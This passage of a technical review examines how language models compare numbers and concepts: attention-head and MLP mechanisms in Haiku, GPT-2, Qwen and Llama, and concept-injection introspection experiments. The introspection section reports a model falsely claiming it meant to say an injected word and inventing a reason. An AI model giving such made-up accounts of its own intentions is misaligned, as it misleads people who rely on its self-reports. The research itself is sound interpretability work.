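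Scaling up the output of a single concordance or discordance head was also enough to flip the answer, and scaling several heads together had a stronger effect. This shows what a head can do when amplified, which may be more than it normally does. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took larger edits than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that all of the checks must succeed for a "Yes", whereas one clear mismatch is enough for a "No". For example, the size of the answer is enough to reject 24 × 4 = 1023331.

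They also examined the matrix W without using any features and found that its eigenvalues were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. A positive eigenvalue raises the score when the query side and key side contain the same direction, so these signs fit concordance heads that respond to matches and discordance heads that respond to mismatches. Rescaling queries against keys makes vector distance unreliable but leaves W unchanged.

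The same heads seem to check sums. Haiku answers "Yes" to "18+5=23?" and "No" to "18+6=23?". At the token "23", the concordance heads attend more to the second number when the sum is right, and the discordance heads attend more to it when the sum is wrong. The query-side feature responsible is one for numbers that are 5 apart.

This is as close as the concordance heads come to subtraction, since 23 − 18 = 5. But the interval feature is present before the head computes its score. Kamath and colleagues think it reflects the model's ability to recognise sequences that go up in fives. If so, earlier layers have related 18 to 23, and the head only tests whether the number in the question fits the result. The evidence for sums is also weaker than the evidence for the banana example, because it consists of attention patterns and attributions, without the steering experiment.

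The features that the heads fetch from "banana" are mostly generic noun features and differ little between the yellow and red prompts, so it is unclear what information the OV circuits turn into a signal of whether the two things match. It is also not known which properties the heads can check. Kamath and colleagues note that other researchers had found similar "consistency heads" in the early and middle layers of open models, which makes it less likely that the mechanism is specific to Haiku.

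### Did the model mean to say "bread"?

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, proposed a more ambitious role for such heads. To compute a concept vector, Lindsey took the model's internal state after a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average state after the same prompt with other words in place of "bread". Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a "thought", then added a concept vector to the residual stream and asked whether the model detected an injected thought.

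Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injection and named the right concept in about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A response counted as successful only if it reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so the model couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text.

Another experiment comes closer to testing for a comparison. Lindsey showed the model a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind, but filled in the response with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When Lindsey asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that, the model typically said it was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the concept vector for "bread" added before the word appears. This time the model often claimed that it had intended to say "bread", and made up a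 reason why.

Lindsey also checked simpler explanations. Adding the vector after the word, while the model read the question about its intentions, had no similar effect. A random concept was less effective than the matching one, so a general disturbance can't account for the result. To make sure that the injection hadn't just overwritten the original sentence, Lindsey measured how well the model could still copy it out.

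These results show that the model's answer depends on its internal state before the word appeared, but not which components use that state. Lindsey names the QK circuit of concordance heads as "a natural candidate", in which the query would represent the word in the response and the key would represent the word the model had been about to produce. The paper does not test this. The injection might instead make bread seem relevant to the earlier conversation, so that the word looks reasonable when the model evaluates it afresh.

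One could find out by adapting the banana experiment to edit only the queries or keys of the candidate heads, then checking whether the model changes its answer about having meant the word. Lindsey also found that this experiment worked best with injections slightly past the middle of the model, while the detection experiment worked best about two thirds of the way through. The two abilities therefore probably rely on different mechanisms, and evidence about the heads behind one does not apply to the other.

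### Finding one altered word among ten

The most detailed study of attention heads in such experiments is by Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They show a model ten labelled words and add a concept vector at one of them, or at none. The model has to give the label of the altered word or answer "none". The text is the same in every case, so the model can't get the answer from it. They take the answer from the logits, the model's raw scores for possible next tokens, before the model has written anything.

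They tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B with six sets of labels. On average, the models named the right word in 54%, 44% and 66% of the runs with an injection, compared with 10% for picking one of the ten words at random. Without an injection, they correctly answered "none" in 89%, 63% and 88% of cases.

These figures come from favourable conditions. Zou and colleagues chose the layer and strength that gave the best accuracy, which meant adding vectors three to six times as long as the internal state. They then kept only the 300 concepts that worked best. For a sample of concepts that worked badly, accuracy with digits as labels was 2% in Qwen, 21% in LLaMA and 18% in Gemma.

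Two groups of heads mattered. One group, the gate heads in the middle layers, affects whether the model reports an altered word at all. When Zou and colleagues replaced the outputs of 32 gate heads with those from a run without an injection, Gemma's rate of "none" answers rose from 24% to 81%. Putting outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one raised the rate at which Gemma reported an altered word from 12% to 63%.

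Each model has only one or two router heads, in a later layer, and they affect which word the model names. When Zou and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the token after a different word, the models named that word in 63% (Qwen), 70% (LLaMA) and 36% (Gemma) of runs. When the researchers combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another, the models named the second word in about 38 to 40% of runs and the first in at most 5%.

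The router heads look much like retrieval heads. If anything in this circuit compares the altered word with what the model would expect, the gate heads are the better candidates.

### A term's size is not its effect

To find out why the gate heads' attention changes, Zou and colleagues split the change in each score into a key term and a query term, as described earlier. Their key term includes the joint part. They then subtracted one term at a time from the gate heads' scores. They measured the change in attention by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. These are the results for the concepts that worked well, with digits as labels:

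| | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in attention without the query term | 0.035 | 0.013 | 0.121 |
| Change in attention without the key term | 0.158 | 0.041 | 0.398 |
| Right word named, nothing removed | 48.3% | 69.3% | 83.7% |
| Right word named without the query term | 43.6% | 67.3% | 83.1% |
| Right word named without the key term | 32.1% | 65.4% | 58.2% |

Across all three models and both groups of concepts, removing the key term changed the attention distribution about 3 to 7 times as much as removing the query term, even though the two terms were similar in size. Over the full context, the query term was 0.63 to 1.63 times as large as the key term.

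The softmax explains how this is possible. Suppose a head gives ten positions equal scores, so that each has a weight of 0.1. Adding 1 to every score and adding 3.16 to a single score are changes of the same length, √10 ≈ 3.16, when each is treated as a vector of ten numbers. But the first change cancels in the softmax and leaves the weights as they were, while the second raises one position's weight to 0.72. The query term in Zou and colleagues' models resembled the first change, because it was spread thinly over more than 80 positions.

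A researcher who ranks the parts of a score change by size may pick out one that does almost nothing. The change in attention isn't a reliable measure of the effect on the answer either. In both LLaMA and Gemma, removing the key term changed attention about three times as much as removing the query term. In LLaMA, removing the key term lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points, compared with 2 for the query term. In Gemma, the drops were 25 points and less than 1.

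Differences between concepts follow a similar pattern. For concepts that worked well, the main change in the keys was only 8 to 22% larger than for those that worked badly, but it was better aligned with the query, so the score at the token after the altered word changed 1.8 to 5.3 times as much.

The importance of the key term suggests that the injection leaves a trace in the keys, which a query that is largely the same with or without an injection can pick up. A head that responds to one fixed kind of trace would produce this result without comparing two things. In a concordance head, the query has to vary with one item and the key with the other, and the score has to depend on the pair. Zou and colleagues did not vary the two sides independently, and their key term includes the joint effect of changing both, so their split can't identify such a head.

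The scores also don't explain most of what the gate heads do. Without the key term, the models still kept between 66% and 94% of their correct answers. Zou and colleagues also split the change in the gate heads' outputs into a part due to changed values and a part due to changed attention. Removing the value part reduced accuracy from 48% to 4% in Qwen, from 69% to 54% in LLaMA and from 84% to 14% in Gemma. Removing the attention part reduced it only to 39%, 68% and 74%. These figures somewhat understate the role of attention, because the value part again includes the joint effect, which here is the gain from attending more to positions whose values have changed. Still, the gate heads seem to matter mainly because they fetch altered information, much of which they would have fetched even if their attention had not changed.

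### A suppressed "no"

A rival account of how models detect injected thoughts hardly involves attention. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma3-27B with transcoders, which are trained separately to stand in for the MLPs and divide their computation into features. They asked the model Lindsey's question about injected thoughts, using 500 concepts.

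Macar and colleagues propose that the model says "No" by default and that an injection turns this default off. Late-layer features that promote "No" are most active when there is no injection. They call these features gates, but they are MLP features, unrelated to Zou and colleagues' gate heads. Hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers, which they call evidence carriers, each respond to injections in particular directions and weakly suppress the gates. When enough evidence carriers are active, the model stops defaulting to "No".

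Several interventions support this. When Macar and colleagues injected concepts but reset the top 200 gates to their values without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Disabling the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. Disabling the 200 features that most directly promote "Yes" made no meaningful difference to detection, so detection depends more on removing a "No" than on adding a "Yes".

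This account and the matching account predict that different interventions will prevent detection. If attention heads detect an injection by comparing two items, disrupting attention should prevent detection. Macar and colleagues found that disabling any one attention layer had little effect, but replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45 with its average from runs without an injection reduced detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. That MLP was also the only component that noticeably raised detection when they copied its output into a run without an injection.

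Disabling one layer at a time could miss heads in different layers that compensate for each other, as Macar and colleagues acknowledge. The importance of attention may also differ between the two studies simply because the injections occur at different positions. In Lindsey's design, the injection continues throughout the response, so it is already present where the model begins its answer. In Zou and colleagues' task, the injection is at an earlier word, and only attention can carry information about it to the end of the prompt. Their results would then show that heads are needed to transport the evidence, but not whether heads or MLPs evaluate it.

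### A general bias, or a rise in uncertainty

The most deflationary explanation is that an injection disturbs the model's answers in general. It may push the model towards "Yes" whatever the question. Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, proposes instead that it raises the entropy of the model's answers, so a confident "No" moves towards "Yes" and vice versa.

Both versions predict that injections also affect unrelated questions. Lindsey had tested this by injecting concepts while asking other questions whose answer is "No", and found no rise in "Yes" answers. Sridharan objects that counting answers can miss a shift toward "Yes". If the logit for "Yes" starts 2 below the logit for "No" and rises by 4, the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" goes from 12% to 88%. If it starts 10 below, the same rise takes the probability from 0.005% to 0.25%, and the model still answers "No".

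Sridharan therefore measured the logits themselves in 14 open models. On average, injections moved the answers to the question about injected thoughts and to factual questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" towards "Yes" by nearly the same amount, but the models differed widely. In a small Qwen model, the answer about injected thoughts moved 4.1 further than the factual answers, and in a larger Qwen model it moved 2.8 less.

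How far a model's answer to a question shifted depended largely on how confident the model was initially, as the uncertainty version predicts. Questions whose answer is "Yes", such as "Is the Earth round?", gave a sharper test, because a general push towards "Yes" and a rise in uncertainty should shift the answers in opposite directions. Some models shifted towards "No", which supports the uncertainty version, but others didn't, and Sridharan describes the results as very mixed.

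Another of Sridharan's tests is directly relevant to matching. The prompt asked whether the model detected a thought about oceans, and the injected concept was either oceans or something distant in meaning, such as masquerades. A head that checks the word in the question against the injected concept should produce more "Yes" answers when the two agree. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference.

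In a reply to the post, a researcher from another team objected that Sridharan had left the injection on while the models answered. This adds noise where the answer is read off and makes the model more likely to name the injected concept whether or not it has detected anything. The researcher's team injects a concept early in the conversation and stops the injection before the model responds. Macar and colleagues describe an experiment of this type by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The detection rate was 0.3% by default and rose to 39.9% when the prompt included accurate information about how introspection works.

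Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts, A and B, and injected A − B and B − A separately. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of the two injections could trigger it. For concepts that the model detects easily, both injections triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. This is evidence against a simple push towards "Yes" along one direction, but not against a rise in uncertainty, which a disturbance in either direction might cause.

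The ten-word task better separates detection from uncertainty. A model that became less certain might stop answering "none", but it wouldn't be expected to pick the altered word more often than the other nine. Zou and colleagues also injected random vectors of the same length as the concept vectors. The models then named the right word in 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of runs, and reported an altered word no more often than they did without an injection. The size of the disturbance therefore can't explain these results, although it may still contribute to the yes-or-no answers that Sridharan studied.

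None of this is specific evidence that attention heads make a comparison. A suppressed "no" explains the detection experiments at least as well, and the ten-word task requires only a recognisable trace of the injection in the keys or values. The experiment with the unintended "bread" is still the best behavioural evidence that the model matches two items, because the injected concept had to agree with the word in the response. However, no one has yet identified the heads or MLPs that produce the effect.

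## The case that comparison happens after attention

In the best-understood cases where a language model compares written numbers, attention heads only bring the numbers together, and MLPs compare them. The evidence comes from an older study of GPT-2 small and a far more detailed one of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

### Years in GPT-2 small

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, obtained the GPT-2 small result mentioned earlier, using sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". They added up the probabilities the model gave to two-digit endings above 32 and subtracted the probabilities of all other two-digit endings. This difference averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences, out of a possible 100%. The model is now old, but most later work on number comparison starts from this study.

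To find the components responsible, they used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one component sends to another and leaves its other connections alone. They replaced the start year with 01. A component that normally raises the probability of years after 32 would then do so for years after 01, including wrong ones such as 15. The MLPs of layers 8 to 11 had the largest direct effects on the prediction. The start year could reach these MLPs only through attention, and they traced that route to seven heads in layers 5 to 9.

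They then converted each component's output into scores for the tokens in the vocabulary. The heads raised the start year itself most. The MLPs of layers 9 and 10 raised the years after it, and the MLP of layer 11 raised roughly the next 50 years. So the MLPs compute which years are later, using the start year that the heads supply.

In a final test, giving the 01 sentences to everything outside this circuit lowered the score only to 72.7%. Giving them to the circuit instead lowered it to −36.6%, which means the model preferred the wrong years.

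This result is limited evidence about attention because the sentence contains only one complete year. The other years are candidates for the next token and have no position in the text, so no attention score could have compared them with 32. The study shows that MLPs can apply an ordering of numbers, but a model might still use attention to compare two numbers that both appear in its text.

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) split the query-key matrix of each of three heads into 64 pairs of directions. Each pair adds one term to the score. They trained a mask to switch off as many pairs as possible without changing the model's predictions much. In head 1 of layer 9, one pair gave the start year the highest term in every sentence, and another did so in 99.8% of them. A pair in head 9 of layer 6 also gave the start year the highest term in every sentence.

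Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these directions encode numerical comparison, but their measurements only show that the directions find the year. A direction that compares years would score 1732 differently from 1798, and the paper reports averages over all years, which would hide that difference. A direction can also find the year without being important. One pair in head 1 of layer 9 favoured the start year in 90.9% of sentences, yet the mask switched it off almost completely. With about 95% of directions removed, the model made its original prediction in only 33% of cases, though a different prediction could still be correct because this task has many correct answers.

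### Distributed alignment search

The study of Qwen2.5 uses a technique for finding the part of an internal state that holds a particular quantity, such as the size of the first number. The technique builds on interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the researcher uses a simple hypothesis about the model to predict its answer after the patch. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of interventions in which the model gives the predicted answer. A score of 1 means that every intervention has the same effect in the network as in the hypothesis (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025).

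The difficulty is knowing which part to replace, because a quantity rarely has a neuron to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its two neurons contain the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8:

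| Inputs | Neurons | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (−0.34, 0.94) | 0.60 | false |
| (1, 1) | (0.60, 1.28) | 1.88 | true |

Suppose we want to transfer the first input from the second row to the first, which should make the answer "true". Replacing the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer stays "false". If we first rotate the neurons back by 20 degrees, the two coordinates are the inputs. Replacing the first coordinate and rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), and the answer is "true".

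Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation while the model's weights stay frozen. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes IIA as a score on interventions not used in training. Testing on new interventions matters because the training maximises IIA itself, as *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) notes. With only 16 training examples, Hindupur and colleagues got a perfect IIA on those examples but 0.688 on new ones, and they used 128 from then on.

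Even a perfect IIA on new data does not by itself show that a model has computed a comparison. Geiger and colleagues trained a model to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS found a part of the model's state that seemed to hold the relation between the two words, with an IIA of 100%. But that part could be split into one piece for each word, so it stored the two words separately, and the model had not yet computed their relation. In another network, trained to judge whether pairs of items are equal, the part that held the equality could not be split this way.

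### The maximum of two numbers in Qwen2.5

Hindupur and colleagues gave Qwen one worked example, then asked it to complete sentences such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is". Qwen answers correctly for every pair of different two-digit numbers. A successful patch transfers only which position holds the larger number, so a patch from (99, 61) into a run on (12, 61) should change the answer from 61 to 12.

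After layer 13, a single direction in the residual stream at the first number's position encodes that number's size on a roughly logarithmic scale. The representations of numbers also lie on a curve there, but patching this direction alone changed the answer as predicted in 94% of cases.

The head that attends to the first number whatever its value is head 14 of layer 14. It writes the first number into the residual stream at the second number's position. The second number is already there, along a different direction. The cosine between the two directions is −0.08, so they are almost perpendicular, and the residual stream becomes

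x = v₁ f₁(first number) + v₂ f₂(second number)

where v₁ and v₂ are the directions and f₁ and f₂ describe how far along them each number lies.

This addition doesn't compare 99 and 61, because they remain separate, like the two coordinates of a point on a plane. In the earlier example of subtraction by addition, a head wrote −5 along the same direction as 7, which left only 2.

The next table gives the share of 400 cases in which each patch produced the predicted first digit. (A dash means that the paper does not report the combination.)

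| What the patch replaced | First number differs between runs | Second number differs between runs |
|---|---|---|
| v₁, in the output of head 14 | 46.0% | 0% |
| v₁, in the residual stream after layer 14's attention | 71.0% | – |
| v₂, after layer 13 | 0% | 79.0% |
| Whole plane of v₁ and v₂ | 81.0% | 94.8% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Answer direction after layer 15 | 100% | 65.5% |

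The plane has only two dimensions but does almost as well as the entire residual stream. The rise from 46% to 71% suggests that head 14 is the main source of the first number at this position but not the only one. The researchers also moved the state to chosen points on the plane, using a nine-by-nine grid of number pairs. Qwen's answer switched along a line roughly parallel to the one where the two numbers are equal.

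A single neuron could in principle apply this boundary, because a straight line separates the cases where the first number is larger from the rest. Qwen instead uses two stages. In the MLP of layer 14, some neurons detect that the numbers fall within a certain range, and others compare the numbers only within a certain range. Neurons in the MLP of layer 15 combine these partial results and, over the whole range, respond positively when the second number is larger and negatively when it is smaller. They write the result along a single direction. The last row of the table tests this direction. DAS found it using cases where only the first number differed, which may be why it works less well when the second number differs.

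To check that these neurons do the comparing, Hindupur and colleagues ranked all 37,888 neurons in the two MLPs by their estimated effect on the answer. Twelve neurons, six in each layer, were among the top 20 both when the first number differed and when the second did. The researchers then patched the plane again while freezing these twelve neurons at their old values. Both numbers had reached the right position, but the patch lost much of its effect, and Qwen often kept its old answer.

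This account has gaps. Replacing the *whole* state at the first number after layer 13 produced the predicted digit in only 7.2% of cases, although that patch includes the direction that worked in 94%. Something else in the state must counteract it. A patch along one direction also creates a state that Qwen might never reach by itself, so the 94% result shows that the direction can steer Qwen but doesn't establish that Qwen normally relies on it. However, retraining from a different starting point gave nearly the same direction, and v₂ came from principal component analysis, which doesn't train on the answer.

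The researchers used principal component analysis for v₂ because the direction DAS found at the second number after layer 13 partly encoded which number was larger. This is another gap in the case, since some of the comparison seems to take place before head 14 copies anything.

Hindupur and colleagues claim sufficiency, not necessity, for most of their results. Their patches show which directions can change the answer, but Qwen might still answer correctly without those directions by using other routes.

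### What a query-key measure would show

Patching v₁ in the output of head 14 changed Qwen's verdict in 46% of cases, even though it left the head's queries, keys, scores and weights unchanged. Patching the plane, which happens after all of layer 14's attention, changed the verdict in 81% or more. Measuring queries, keys or scores up to that point would show no difference between the patched and unpatched runs.

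A detailed measure could even suggest a comparison that the head does not make. Suppose the query at the second number b is (b, 1, 0) and the key at the first number a is (0, 1, a). The score is always 1, so the head attends to the first number whatever the two values are, as head 14 does. Now apply contrastive covariance to two cases, (60, 10), where the first number is larger, and (10, 60), where it is smaller. The difference between the two matrices has an entry of −50 for b and one of +50 for a. A researcher would find directions in these entries that seem to separate the two cases, but the diagonal of the difference matrix adds up to 0, which shows that the score is the same in both.

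### Three numbers, and a head that follows the answer

With three numbers, Qwen does have a head whose attention depends on which is largest. At each number, the model works out whether that number is the largest so far. For 40, 70 and 55, the second number is the largest so far and the third is not. At the third number, heads 14 and 18 of layer 14 bring in the first two numbers, and MLP neurons in layers 14 and 15 again make the comparison. If the third number is not the largest, the model does not record at that position which of the other two is.

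At the last token of the prompt, head 27 of layer 20 then attends to the position of the largest number. The yes-or-no results are already present after layer 15, so the head probably just looks them up, much as the heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku did when they found the date of the end of World War II. Anyone searching for heads whose weights change with the numbers would find head 27 and might conclude that it compares them.

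It is still unknown how head 27 selects a number. In a rising sequence such as 40, 55, 70, every number is the largest so far when it appears, so the head can't just attend to any position with a yes. Hindupur and colleagues suggest that Qwen selects the latest yes. The evidence for three numbers is also weaker, because patches changed the answer too rarely for IIA to be useful, so the researchers instead measured how far the model's preferences moved.

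### Do other models do the same?

Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" All six answered with at least 98% accuracy. The researchers then swapped the two numbers and patched the output of one head at a time between the two versions of the prompt. They scored each patch, with 1 meaning that it carried over the whole difference in the answer. They also used principal component analysis to check whether the "Yes" and "No" cases were already separate in the residual stream entering the strongest head's layer.

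| Model | Strongest head | Second | Third | Cases already separate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.07 | No |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 | No |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.16 | No |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.12 | No |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.07 | Yes |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | Yes |

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models share a localised circuit. One or two heads in the second half of the model write a "greater than" signal, which later neurons turn into "Yes" or "No". In Qwen2.5-3B, pushing the output of either main head along its leading direction shifted the answer roughly in proportion to the push and often reversed it. In Llama and Gemma, the signal appeared earlier and seemed to be spread over more components.

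Llama's strongest head stands out from the rest more than Qwen2.5-7B's does, and only Gemma lacks a clearly strongest head, so the scores alone don't divide the models neatly. The layer where the two cases separate is better evidence for a difference between the families. In Llama, they separate by layer 13, before its strongest head in layer 15.

The study also infers that the Qwen heads create the signal themselves, because the residual stream entering their layer doesn't yet separate the cases. But a head reads from other positions. If the comparison had already taken place at the second number, the last token would show no sign of it until a head fetched the result. (The first two principal components can also miss a signal that accounts for little of the total variation.)

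This alternative would reconcile the two studies of Qwen2.5-7B. Hindupur and colleagues found the completed result of the comparison at the second number after layer 15, and the strongest head that Bhardia and colleagues found is in layer 18. That head may only move the result to the end of the prompt. The two studies used different prompts, so this still needs testing, for example by patching the result at the second number and checking whether the head's output changes.

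### Quantities with units

Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m is harder, because the larger numeral belongs to the smaller length. A model could convert both to metres first, or it could compare the numerals and the units separately and combine the results. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested these possibilities on seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families.

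With numerals r₁ and r₂ and unit sizes s₁ and s₂, the correct answer depends on the sign of

(log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the numeral difference is about 1.96 and the unit difference is −2. The sum is −0.04, so the second length is slightly larger. The models were accurate when the sum was far from zero and made many more mistakes when it was close.

Sasaki and colleagues then fitted linear models to predict how strongly the language model favored one answer. The table gives R², the share of the variation that each set of predictors explains, for lengths in Qwen3-4B-Base. In close pairs, the longer length is at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

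| Predictors | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The correct sum | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a common scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Sizes of the numeral and unit differences | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Only the signs of these differences | 0.817 | 0.763 |

For close pairs, the model's preference depends mostly on which numeral is larger and which unit is larger, and hardly at all on the size of either difference. This looks more like two tests of order than a subtraction. A model that used only these two orderings would have to give the same answer for 110 cm against 1.2 m as for 130 cm against 1.2 m, and would get one of them wrong.

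To test whether the models represent the two differences internally, the researchers used DAS with two source prompts for each intervention. Suppose the first source compares 500 cm with 2 m, and the second compares 3 m with 8 km. The intervention takes the numeral difference from the first (2.4) and the unit difference from the second (−3). Their sum is −0.6, so the model should choose the second quantity, regardless of the quantities in the original prompt.

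They compared the division into a numeral difference and a unit difference with three others: the two quantities on a common scale, the two numerals and two units separately, and the numeral difference together with the two separate units. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the numeral and unit differences gave the highest IIA at every reported layer, though the others also did better than chance. The effects were strongest at the last token of the second unit, and the other models showed the same pattern.

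The comparison with the common scale is the fairest, because both hypotheses have two variables with 512 dimensions each. The other two hypotheses have more variables, with fewer dimensions each. So there is good evidence that the models keep numerals together and units together, and don't mainly convert each quantity to a common scale.

It is less clear that the two parts of the state represent a *difference*. If the first part held both numerals, 500 and 2, and the second held both units, m and km, the intervention would make the model compare 500 m with 2 km and again choose the second quantity. Storing both numerals would therefore produce the same answers as storing their difference, which is the problem Geiger and colleagues ran into with "dog" and "mammal". Each part has 512 dimensions, which is plenty of room for both numerals. Sasaki and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis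 doesn't identify the components responsible, so it can't settle whether these are attention heads or MLPs.

### Do these findings conflict with line breaking?

Gurnee and colleagues found boundary heads in Haiku that compare two numbers in their attention scores, while Hindupur and colleagues found a head in Qwen2.5 that only copies. The second paper mainly contrasts curved and straight representations of numbers, although its title, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, presents it as a counterpart to the first. Whether the comparison happens before or after attention is a separate question. The head with query (a, 1) and key (1, −b) subtracts within the attention score using only straight directions, and an MLP could equally read numbers from a curve.

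The two tasks also require different results. Qwen's task, naming the larger of two numbers, requires only their order, and a threshold on a straight scale is enough to determine it. Haiku's task requires the number of characters remaining, and a straight scale can't produce heads that respond most strongly at one particular number.

Haiku's later comparison, between the remaining characters and the next word, is much closer to Qwen's method because it also relies on addition in the residual stream. As in Qwen, the answer is yes or no. The kind of result a task needs may therefore influence where the comparison takes place, but with so few examples this is only a guess.

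The choice of model could also explain the difference. Nobody has published a test of how Haiku picks the larger of two written numbers. In the nearest case, the sum "18+5=23?", Haiku's attention does vary with the numbers, but the heads check for a match rather than for order. Hindupur and colleagues studied only one operation in one model. An experiment on a single open model would separate the two explanations. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct would suit this because Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen have already found components in it that compare the current position with a target length. One could ask it for the maximum of two numbers, freeze the attention weights of those components, and see whether patching one of the numbers still changes the answer.

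## What would show that a model subtracts

Freezing a head's attention weights can show where a comparison takes place, but not that the comparison is a subtraction. A head that only checks which number is larger, or that reacts to only one of the numbers, might give the same result. To tell these apart, a researcher has to choose the numbers carefully.

### Which numbers to test

Suppose an experimenter fixes a at 50, varies b, and finds that a head's score correlates perfectly with a − b. The head might be computing −b instead, or −ab. With a fixed, all three fall in a straight line as b rises, so they correlate perfectly with one another. The pairs (20, 10) and (60, 50) are enough to separate them, and two more pairs separate some other rivals:

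| Function | (20, 10) | (60, 50) | (50, 60) | (60, 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − b | 10 | 10 | −10 | 30 |
| −b | −10 | −50 | −60 | −30 |
| −ab | −200 | −3,000 | −3,000 | −1,800 |
| log a − log b | 0.69 | 0.18 | −0.18 | 0.69 |
| Size of a − b without its sign | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 if a > b, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Real measurements are noisy, so it is better to test a full grid, such as the 81 combinations in which a and b each take the values 10, 20 and so on up to 90. The prompts should also vary in wording and put a before b in half the cases, because some heads attend more to whichever number comes first.

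Even on this grid, a high correlation with a − b is weak evidence that a head subtracts, because the difference of logarithms correlates with a − b at 0.95, the order of the numbers at 0.86, and −b at 0.71. A stricter test compares cells along a diagonal, where a − b is constant. Eight cells have a − b = 10, from (20, 10) to (90, 80), and a head that subtracts must respond equally to all of them. The difference of logarithms drops from 0.69 to 0.12 along this diagonal.

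One can also fit the measurements with

y = α + βa + γb + δab

Subtraction requires β and γ to be equal and opposite, and δ to be 0. The experimenter should fit the rival formulas to the same cells and test which best predicts held-out cells, preferably ones containing numbers that don't appear in the fitted cells.

Experiments often test only a restricted set of problems. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) tested subtraction only with a larger than b, so its results can't distinguish the signed difference from its size. The distinction matters because *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* (2025) found that when a was smaller than b, models often gave the right digits but left out the minus sign, even though classifiers could read the sign from their internal states. A model can evidently represent both the size and the sign of a difference without combining them in its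 answer.

Hindupur and colleagues restricted their patching experiments to numbers at least 10 apart with different first digits. This made sense because Qwen2.5 writes numbers digit by digit, so the first digit then identifies the answer. But those experiments can't show what happens when the two numbers are nearly equal. To study individual neurons, they dropped the first-digit rule and used a grid with 23 values of each number, which let them distinguish neurons that compare the two numbers from neurons that respond to a range of values.

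### A stored difference in Llama

A better test uses large numbers with small differences between them, which makes it easier to separate the difference from the numbers themselves. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, gave the model lists of numbers between 0 and 999. Each step from one number to the next was between −9 and 9, and the second half of the list repeated the steps of the first half from a different starting point. To continue the list, the model has to find the right earlier step and add it to the last number.

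From about layer 7, a linear probe could read a step from the internal state at the number where the step ended, with an R² above 0.8, but not from the state at a much later number. The researchers then gave the model a list of only 100s and patched in the state that contained a step from another list. They also patched in the last token's queries so that the model would attend to that state. This raised the probability of 100 plus the step. The step therefore affected a number unrelated to the ones that produced it, which is close to what subtraction in the strict sense requires.

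The model's R² of 0.9958 overstates how well it predicts, because the next number is always close to the last one. Its predictions had an average error of 4.27, and repeating the last number would give an average error of about 5. The patching experiment avoids this problem because it used 100 lists that the model had continued exactly.

A linear probe can also do the subtraction itself if the state contains the two numbers separately, though here the state would have to encode each number to within a few units. The study does not identify which component subtracts. It could be attention, addition in the residual stream or an MLP.

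### Can the difference reach the output?

If a head's scores are all a − bⱼ, a grid of its raw scores will show a perfect subtraction, but the head passes on nothing about a, because a cancels in the softmax, as shown earlier.

An attention sink with a fixed score of 0 solves this. With one number, the weight on it is then

1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and almost flat at the ends. A single head therefore can't distinguish well among both small differences and large ones. If the head's score is (a − b)/10, differences of 10 and 50 give weights of 0.73 and 0.99, but differences of 1 and 2 give 0.52 and 0.55.

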